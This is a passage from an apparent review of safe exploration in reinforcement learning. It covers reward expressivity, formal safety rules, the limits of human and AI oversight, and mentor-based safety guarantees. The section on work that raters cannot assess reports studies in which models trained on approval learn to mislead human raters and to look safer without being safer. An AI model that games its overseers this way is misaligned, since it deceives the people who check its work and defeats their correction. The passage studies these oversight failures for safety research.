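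*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to a wider family of problems that includes constrained MDPs. In general, no fixed reward function can express these problems, but an algorithm can treat them as a game between a player that chooses the policy and one that chooses the costs.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under its interpretation of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Limits on an average can violate two of these conditions.

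One is independence, which says that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A if each option comes with the same chance of getting C instead. Under the robot's rule, always taking the longer route is better than always taking the shortcut, because always taking the shortcut breaks the rule. If both options are changed so that there is a 50% chance that the robot takes the longer route anyway, the first is still the longer route every time, but the second becomes the coin toss. The second option is now better because it obeys the rule and saves time, so the preference has reversed.

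The other condition is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. A person who refuses any chance of a death, however small, in exchange for punctual deliveries violates this condition. Few people live by that principle, since most accept a small risk of a death when they drive to the shops. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can't encode goals that are impossible to compare or to measure on a common scale.

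Bowling and colleagues neither accept nor reject the reward hypothesis. Their result could mean that limits on averages are irrational or that the five conditions are too strict. The dispute has limited importance for safe exploration because it concerns limits on averages, which Brunke and colleagues place at the weakest level of safety. If a rule forbids certain actions outright, the designer can remove them from the MDP, along with any actions that might make a forbidden one unavoidable. An ordinary reward is then enough to specify the rest of the task.

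Other formal languages have different gaps. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several reward functions used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Temporal logic, which many shields use, can express some rules that depend on history, but it expresses degrees of preference poorly. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, a formula can only divide policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst. It therefore makes sense to use a formula for what is forbidden and a reward for everything else.

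The better argument for separate constraints is that people find them easier to write. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), a designer can typically fold constraints into the reward, but specifying them directly is often much easier.

### Where written limits work

Engineers in several fields rely on written definitions of unsafe states. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. A traffic signal must never show green to two streams of traffic that cross. When a technician stands beside an industrial robot to teach it a movement by hand, safety standards limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second. These rules are short and use quantities that instruments can measure.

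Pushmeet Kohli, who researches how to make AI systems robust, compares AI safety with programming. Programs have always failed to match what people intended, and engineers have learned to find the errors in critical systems, such as traffic lights, through heavy testing and formal proof. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, likes the comparison but sees an important difference. Mistakes can do extreme harm in both cases, but he expects that people can formally specify what traffic lights must do and thinks nobody can do this for the advanced general systems that concern him. Kohli also regards working out the specification as one of the major challenges and wants more research on learning specifications, so the two disagree mainly about whether this is a new kind of problem.

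Shah's contrast seems right, partly because the rule for traffic lights covers only the lamps. Whether two cars collide also depends on the drivers, who know what a red light means and mostly obey it. A self-driving car has to avoid drivers who run red lights, so its designer needs rules about cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Aviation's rules cover more, but they took decades to write. Many were written in response to a crash, and a safe explorer is supposed to learn without such accidents.

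| Task | A rule that helps | How hard the rest is to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Running a turbine | Keep heat and vibration below set values | Slight: engineers know the hazards and can measure them |
| Moving an arm inside a cage | Stop when anybody opens the gate | Slight: the cage keeps people and most surprises out |
| Driving on public roads | Keep a minimum distance from other road users | Considerable: the car must recognise people and predict what they will do |
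| Helping in a home | Stay away from the stove | Severe: there are many hazards, and most depend on who is there |
| Acting for somebody on a computer | Never send money without approval | Severe: almost any message or command can do harm in some context |

### Specifications drafted by language models

Much of the work of writing specifications is translation, and language models are good at translation. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reviews several projects that use them to turn written safety rules into formal ones, and concludes that this is feasible. One of these systems, Safety Chip, translates instructions into linear temporal logic and then checks a robot's plans against the formulas. In that language, "never be in the kitchen while the stove is on" becomes

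G( stove_on → ¬in_kitchen )

where G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

Someone still has to connect "stove_on" to the right sensor in a particular house. *GinSign* (2025) addresses this step, called grounding. The original sentence may also be ambiguous. For instance, "Stay out of the kitchen until the stove is off" doesn't specify what the robot should do if somebody turns the stove on again. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents an agent that asks the user to clarify requirements as it translates them into signal temporal logic, a version of the language that also handles measured quantities and deadlines. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing translation systems.

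Most robotics research in this area has language models write rewards instead. *From Words to Safety* observes that these methods typically trade safety off against other objectives or ignore it, and that only a handful of projects derive explicit constraints from language. One of those projects needs heavy manual engineering, and another handles only restrictions similar to obstacle avoidance. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists the remaining problems with rewards derived from language. They can fail when the words don't match what the agent observes or contain hidden biases from the language model, and somebody has to verify them so that the agent doesn't exploit their mistakes.

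Language models can probably help most with hazards that designers forget. Asked what could go wrong when a robot carries a box across a living room, a model can list vases, pets and trailing cables in a few seconds. It can also draft new rules when the robot moves to a different house. But it can't fix a camera that fails to detect people, and a hospital would still have to decide how many bumps to accept.

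The agent in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* has to discover the rules for itself. It reads a description of a gridworld's layout and the effects of actions, with no mention of safety, and learns about danger from one-bit signals. A specification discovered this way could save designers a lot of work if people can read and correct it. However, because the agent learns from experience, it may have to push the box into the corner before it can write the rule against doing so.

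A person has to check the specification, whoever drafts it. A formula can be an exact translation of a sentence that didn't quite express what its author meant, and a homeowner who can't read temporal logic won't see the mistake. The software could show examples of what the rule allows and forbids and ask whether they look right, but the quality of the rule would then be limited by how well the homeowner judges those examples.

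## How far human judgement can be relied on

Overseers, raters and people who check a drafted rule all supply judgements that an agent treats as the definition of "safe". This works only if there are enough judgements and they are accurate and reasonably consistent.

### When harm is rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, and an overseer misjudges 1% of catastrophic actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are catastrophic, and the overseer blocks 99 of them and lets one through. The overseer also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only about 1% of the blocked actions are catastrophic.

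The effect of the overseer's mistakes on a classifier trained on these blocks, like the Blocker in HIRL, depends on whether they are random. If they are, the classifier can still learn to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones easily with enough data, because the overseer blocks 99% of the dangerous actions and only 1% of the harmless ones. But suppose the overseer always blocks fast movements near a shelf, which are harmless. The classifier then learns from 9,999 blocks of these movements and 99 blocks of dangerous actions. It could do very well on held-out records and still have learned mostly to recognise fast movements near a shelf.

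Training can also magnify people's random mistakes. In two of their games, Saunders and colleagues gave the blocked and unblocked examples equal total weight so that the classifier would not ignore the rare class. In the example above, each block would count about 98 times as much as an unblocked action. The classifier would score an ordinary harmless action at about 0.5 and a catastrophic one above 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 would work well, but a more cautious threshold of 0.3 would block every action.

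A second review removes most of the needless blocks and adds 1% more work. If another person checks the 10,098 blocked actions and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, about 100 harmless actions and 98 dangerous ones stay blocked. Finding the catastrophe that got through would require checking the other 989,902 actions again.

Testing the classifier also takes a lot of labour. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of catastrophes, researchers need to test it on about 300 catastrophic examples without a single miss. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, finding that many means watching three million actions. At the Pong overseers' pace of 0.8 seconds per action, this would take one person about 28 days without a break.

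### People miss what they rarely see

An error rate of 1% is probably optimistic. Psychologists who study baggage screening and radiology have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. In such experiments, the share of targets missed can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 10,000.

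If the overseer in the example missed 30% of catastrophes, 30 would get through instead of one.

People can be more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare, even if it is very dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. When the drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed at least twice as large a share of the most dangerous hazards when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. Each experiment had only 16 or 32 participants, and an overseer usually has longer than a third of a second to spot a danger.

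The effect was much weaker when drivers got no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. This may help overseers, who rarely find out whether an action they blocked would have done harm. But without feedback people can also make the opposite error. When they sort single items along a continuous scale, they tend to widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. Someone who watches a well-behaved agent for a month might unintentionally widen their definition of "unsafe" and start to block actions they allowed in the first week.

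The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Overseers could get similar practice from simulated catastrophes between periods of real monitoring.

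### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Even attentive people disagree about what is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After they removed 19 people for careless work, just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An in-house safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

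Everyday conversations would probably cause less disagreement, since Aroyo and colleagues chose many of theirs for being provocative. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so part of the disagreement may reflect a difference between company policy and public opinion. Still, a model trained on the majority's labels would learn to treat nearly a third of the study's conversations as safe when the experts thought they were not.

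Averaging the labels keeps slightly more information than a majority vote, but it hides the reasons for the disagreement. Suppose 40 people out of 100 call a reply unsafe. The average is 0.4 whether those 40 recognised an insult that the others had never heard or everyone was guessing about an obscure medicine. An agent should probably defer to the 40 in the first case and look for more information in the second, but a cost model that stores only the average has the same value for both.

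Experts don't necessarily agree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated eight qualities on a five-point scale, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use it. The usual measure of consistency, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

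This measure overstates the disagreement, because it also falls when the replies are all of similar quality. Scores were typically only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists. But the psychiatrists disagreed sharply on whether replies made the AI's limits clear. When psychiatrist A gave a reply 4, psychiatrist C gave it 2 in 96% of cases. In interviews, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average score of 3 matches neither standard, and adding more psychiatrists would change the average without resolving the disagreement. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders.

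People are not always consistent with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu asked people to choose between two texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels, and the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, yet the standard accuracy score hardly moved. A developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

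These studies all concern text. People would presumably agree much more about whether a robot may knock down a pedestrian, and an overseer who blocks only such actions has an easier job than a psychiatrist scoring empathy.

### Work that raters cannot assess

A person can see that a robot is about to hit someone, but may not be able to tell whether a 200-line program is safe to run. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge language models' work when given three minutes to check an answer against a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The raters were wrong in 31 to 43% of cases before the models were trained on human approval, and in 46 to 59% afterwards. The top of that range is worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

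The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. This can happen whenever the reward depends on what a rater believes, because a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. The models were small by current standards and the raters were short of time, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or raters with more time. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result, in which training on approval increased both users' satisfaction and the number of misleading statements.

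If the penalty for harm depends on an overseer noticing it, the agent gains nothing by avoiding harm that the overseer can't see. It can therefore look safer after training even when it is no safer.

More effort by the overseer doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was similar across tasks, but their detection rate varied a lot, so confidence was a poor guide to which checks to trust.

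*RLHS* (2025) suggests collecting ratings after people have seen a simulated outcome. In its study of a shopping assistant trained on immediate approval, users' satisfaction dropped significantly once they learned whether the product met their needs. For an agent that explores, the outcome has to come from a simulator, as with Reddy and colleagues' imaginary trajectories. The ratings then help only if the simulator predicts the harm.

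### Judgements in new situations

A learned safety judgement also has to work in situations that nobody labelled, because exploration leads an agent into them. In Road Runner, the agent found a part of the screen where the Blocker failed. Tests on text show that performance can also drop sharply when nothing is searching for mistakes, and that testing only on examples similar to the training data can miss the drop. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest to classify AI systems' reasoning as safe or unsafe, trained a language model on labelled examples. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.834 on held-back examples similar to those in training, but 0.448 on the contest's test set, where the examples were different.

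More labels for each kind of harm may help less than expected. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how often language models gave harmful answers on each topic with that topic's share of their safety training. Under a standard training method, the rate was 24% for malware, which made up 2% of the training prompts, and 22% for illegal activity, which made up 26%. A different training method cut both rates to below 4%, which suggests that how a model learns from labels can matter as much as how many it gets.

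According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limited human oversight should be enough to prevent harm in the average case, but not in rare ones, particularly when circumstances change. The paper suggests handing much of the oversight to cheaper AI judges, which could check far more actions.

### AI raters working from written principles

An AI rater is a language model that labels another system's behaviour according to a set of written principles. It could check a million actions, which would deal with the shortage of labels, but its accuracy is less certain.

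Two studies from 2026 found that AI raters agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI rater and six people judged whether 90 replies broke a stated rule, and the AI rater agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

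Here chance agreement was about 54%, which gives a kappa of (0.867 − 0.54) / 0.46, or 0.71. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used two AI raters and twenty principles. On 80 samples, the AI raters' agreement with three people had a kappa of 0.71 for a model's reasoning and 0.74 for its final answers.

Raters did worse in other studies. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether medical replies showed enough uncertainty. One clinician approved 52% of 50 replies and another approved 70%, and all four AI raters were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three AI raters with the same instructions all agreed on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, although two of them were small models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues that raters need testing on each safety criterion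 separately, including on material that isn't obviously harmful.

The better results probably owe a lot to the narrow question, since "Does this reply break this rule?" is easier to answer than "Is this reply safe?" But whoever writes the rules settles the disagreement. The AI rater will require a reminder in every reply if psychiatrist C writes the principles, but not if A does. Writing the principles therefore involves the same difficulties as writing a safety specification.

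AI raters may also share blind spots. If two people each miss 1% of catastrophes independently, both miss only one in 10,000, but two copies of one model may miss exactly the same 1%. AI raters have some human weaknesses too. When Wu swapped the choices of fifteen AI raters, they detected nearly every swap while their earlier reasoning was in view, but missed more than half without it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

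*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study because it compares several remedies on the same task. People and an AI rater checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI system.

| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people taking the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
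| The same, with people also shown the evidence | 91.3% |

Using several raters helped, but less than it would have if their mistakes were independent. In that case, a majority vote with about five ratings per sentence would have reached roughly 90%. It actually reached 80.6%, which implies that people tend to get the same sentences wrong. Using several raters is therefore a reasonable protection against carelessness, but it does little to correct mistakes that most people make.

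The AI rater's uncertainty also helped identify which sentences people should judge. Jain and colleagues ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its answers agreed. When agreement was 62% or less, people decided instead. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. However, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about. These made up more than half of the remaining errors, and no person would review them under this scheme. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on other sentences.

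Only some kinds of help make raters more accurate. Showing people search results and quotations improved their accuracy, but showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The quotations stopped helping as people gained practice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage from the kinds of AI help they tested.

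Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has done somewhat better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that it raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, whereas advice from a single AI did not help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds a benefit for human judges, but not for AI judges weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which every oversight method tested, including debate, became less successful as the overseen system became stronger. Debate is too slow to stop a robot's arm that is about to hit someone, but it suits the labelling of recordings or plans before the agent acts.

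Hard rules have the longest record, since engineers already rely on them for industrial robot arms and traffic signals. Rules about language have less evidence behind them. The contest entry's best simple rule classified a case as safe if the request was harmless or the system had refused it. This rule scored 0.64, well above the trained classifier's 0.448. However, it used an AI model to judge whether the request was harmful, so only the check for refusals was written by hand.

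A hard rule can also reduce the number of catastrophes the overseer has to catch. Suppose 60 of the 100 catastrophes in the first example involve an arm crossing a marked line, which a light curtain can detect. If the curtain stops all 60 and the overseer misses 30% of the other 40, 12 get through instead of 30.

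## What can be guaranteed in an unfamiliar environment

An engineer who installs a light curtain already knows where the danger is, but in an unfamiliar environment the designer and the agent may not. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two identical doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. In one room it earns 1 point at every step, and in the other it earns nothing. If the agent has to choose a door, it picks the wrong one half the time. If it may stay in the corridor, it is safe there, but it can't learn which door is which by waiting.

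A better algorithm does not help, because any algorithm opens the left door with some probability p. The agent then gets trapped with probability p if the trap is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in one of the two cases the agent loses at least 500 points on average over 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

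Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, which is the difference between the reward it earns and the reward that a reference policy, often the best possible one, would have earned. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Most proofs of low regret assume that the agent can recover from every mistake or that it is reset at the start of each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap adds no regret if nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with low regret by this standard, across broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

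### Why curiosity is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general version of this point. They consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment ν, with probability 1,

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the agent's history h gets longer. V\*(h) is the highest discounted future reward that any policy could expect after that history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V^π(h) is what the agent's own policy π can expect. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. This allows rules that change over time or depend on everything that has happened so far.

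The standard is lenient because it ignores what the agent has already lost. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some course of action would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. They argue that an agent in the real world could reach that condition only by losing much of its ability to act.

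The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the robot by the ledge survives three jumps and would never jump again. Imagine a second world that is identical until the fourth jump, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. The robot has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never jumps a fourth time. In the second world, it therefore always passes up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of jumps, so an asymptotically optimal robot has to keep jumping forever. If each jump has a 0.1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about one in 22,000.

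The theorem relies on Cohen and colleagues' "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's expected reward in the real environment never approaches the maximum. If it did, the robot might have nothing to gain from another jump. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time.

### Giving up the guarantee

The obvious objection is that nobody needs an agent to do well in every computable world. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, even though he could never rule it out.

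A Bayesian agent can make the same choice. It gives each possible world a prior probability and maximises its average reward across them. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 25% chance of giving 1 from the start, a 25% chance of starting to give 1 at some later step, and a 50% chance of never giving any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the second action again.

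Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable world, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which they call reasonable. This undercuts their broader claim that the results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, since AIXI rules out none. The theorem shows that a designer can't have both safety and asymptotic optimality, and asymptotic optimality seems the better one to give up.

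The objection does not help with the two doors, because that problem involves only two worlds and both are plausible. A Bayesian agent with even odds expects half a point per step from opening a door, so it will open one if the corridor gives less than that. Whether the agent is safe depends on the probabilities it started with, and those can favour the right door only if somebody already knew something about the doors.

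### Asking a mentor

A mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust, shows the agent what to do when it asks. A mentor who knows the doors can solve the problem with one answer. Unlike an overseer who blocks dangerous actions, the mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger in an unfamiliar plan. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a person may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions, simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, yet miss the danger when an agent proposes one. But each question takes up human attention, so a useful theorem has to show that the questions become rare.

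Kosoy proves this for a finite list of N possible environments, each with a finite number of states. The advisor must be "sane", which means it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and it takes a best action with at least some small probability. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. It acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

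If the agent plans over a horizon of H steps, its total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and its number of calls to the advisor at most in proportion to H^(1/4). A horizon 16 times longer therefore means about eight times the regret but only twice as many calls. Because the agent sees its rewards, it can learn to do much better than an advisor who is safe but otherwise chooses badly. However, both bounds also grow with N^(3/2). For a list of 100 environments, that is already a factor of 1,000, and a list that short is unlikely to include the real world.

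Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, works with an infinite list of possible environments. It lets a mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent reward of −30. The mentor avoided the traps but wandered at random. Mentee let the mentor act on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still walk into a trap when it acts on mistaken beliefs.

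### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own actions safe too. Their agent starts with the world it considers most probable and adds the next most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those worlds.

Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the left door is the good one, and the corridor gives 0.2 points per step. An agent that maximises its average reward opens the left door, which is worth 0.6 on average. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.5 does the same, because it considers only the more probable world. With β = 0.95, it considers both worlds. Each door is worth nothing in one of them, so the agent stays in the corridor.

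The agent would stay there forever without help. At each step, it therefore draws a world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. The agent asks for help if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. They give no limit on the number of questions or the time this takes, and they know of no such performance limits for environments this general. The mentor can be mediocre, but the agent's list of possible mentor policies and worlds must include the mentor's actual policy and the real world.

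Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause an event E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the agent's prior probability for an imaginary world that matches the real one until E happens and then pays nothing forever. As long as the agent takes this imaginary world into account, causing E has a worst case of zero, so it does something else or asks. Nobody has to define E or even think of it beforehand. This is a striking result, since the hazards that designers forget are the hardest part of writing a specification. It does require E to be simple enough for the agent's world models to represent.

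This guarantee requires an extremely cautious agent. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 50,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent gives the real world more weight by the time it takes over. The guarantee also stops protecting people after the first accident. If the mentor once knocks over a patient and the rewards continue, the agent has evidence against the world in which knocking over a patient ends all reward. Finally, the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of worlds, so nobody could run this agent on a real robot.

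### Learning from similar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of these calculations. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over the run. Keeping the risk small at each step isn't enough, because small risks add up over a long run. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and it has to go to zero.

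They assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. For example, a doctor might treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray the same way. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, using the doctor's answer for one spot on the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

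This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has a right action and a wrong one, and knowing the right action in one section says nothing about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section but has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing catastrophe in the middle. An agent takes a million steps at random points and asks its mentor 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 77,000, although the mentor's own actions carry no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough.

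The second assumption is therefore that the mentor follows a rule from a known and fairly simple class. An example is "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size", where the agent has only one number to learn. The situations also can't be too concentrated in a few places, unless the class meets a stricter condition.

The agent gives a weight to each candidate rule and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before acting, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor gave the answer it is about to use. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes down, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

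When situations differ along n dimensions, the regret over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that means an added risk of about 1% and 100,000 questions. A longer run is safer because the agent sets its distance threshold according to the planned length, which makes it more careful from the start.

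### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps and no resets. The 2025 paper shows that it can, under the same kinds of assumptions. Its proof divides the agent's shortfall into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. An agent that takes the wrong door falls short even if it then acts as well as possible, because it is compared with a mentor who started in the corridor and took the other door.

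Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, but only slightly when n is large. The table shows what this rate implies for the number of questions, again without constants.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
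| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image has far more than 100 dimensions, although a good summary of it might have fewer. The rate is slow because the agent has to cover a large space with questions. Danger does not seem to be the cause, since Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier regret bound, for environments where every error is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. They expect that starting the agent with recorded data could help considerably.

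This agent never sees its rewards, so it can only imitate its mentor, while Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic one can outperform their mentors. Its safety also depends on measuring similarity perfectly. If a delivery robot's description of a corridor omits whether the floor is wet, the robot can't distinguish a wet corridor from a dry one and drives on without asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. Better detectors would make these theorems more useful than better exponents would.

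Experiments on asking for help have pursued an easier goal. Xie and colleagues built an agent that learns to avoid states it cannot leave by itself, but it asks for help only after entering one, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

### Knowledge in two forms

Plaut and colleagues say that their agent has no prior knowledge of the environment, in contrast to methods that provide some, such as a policy already known to be safe. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the agent can ask for help from a mentor who knows what to do, and it starts with a class of rules that includes the mentor's and a way to measure how similar two situations are.

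Plaut and colleagues' assumptions closely resemble those of the methods that grow a safe set. SafeMDP needs a safe place to start and a limit on how fast safety can change with distance. The mentor serves the same purpose as the safe start, but gives the agent a trustworthy action wherever it asks. The constant L corresponds to the limit on how fast safety can change. SafeMDP needs that limit to certify any new state, whereas their agent never uses L. But the bound on the agent's risk is proportional to L, so nobody can calculate how safe a particular run will be without a value for L.

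Kosoy says more directly that nobody can overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge. For any task that people can already do, this knowledge exists, but somebody has to get it into the algorithm. An engineer can write it down as a specification, or a person can supply it by taking part in the learning. Formal methods and human oversight therefore both require outside knowledge, but differ in what form it should take and who should provide it.

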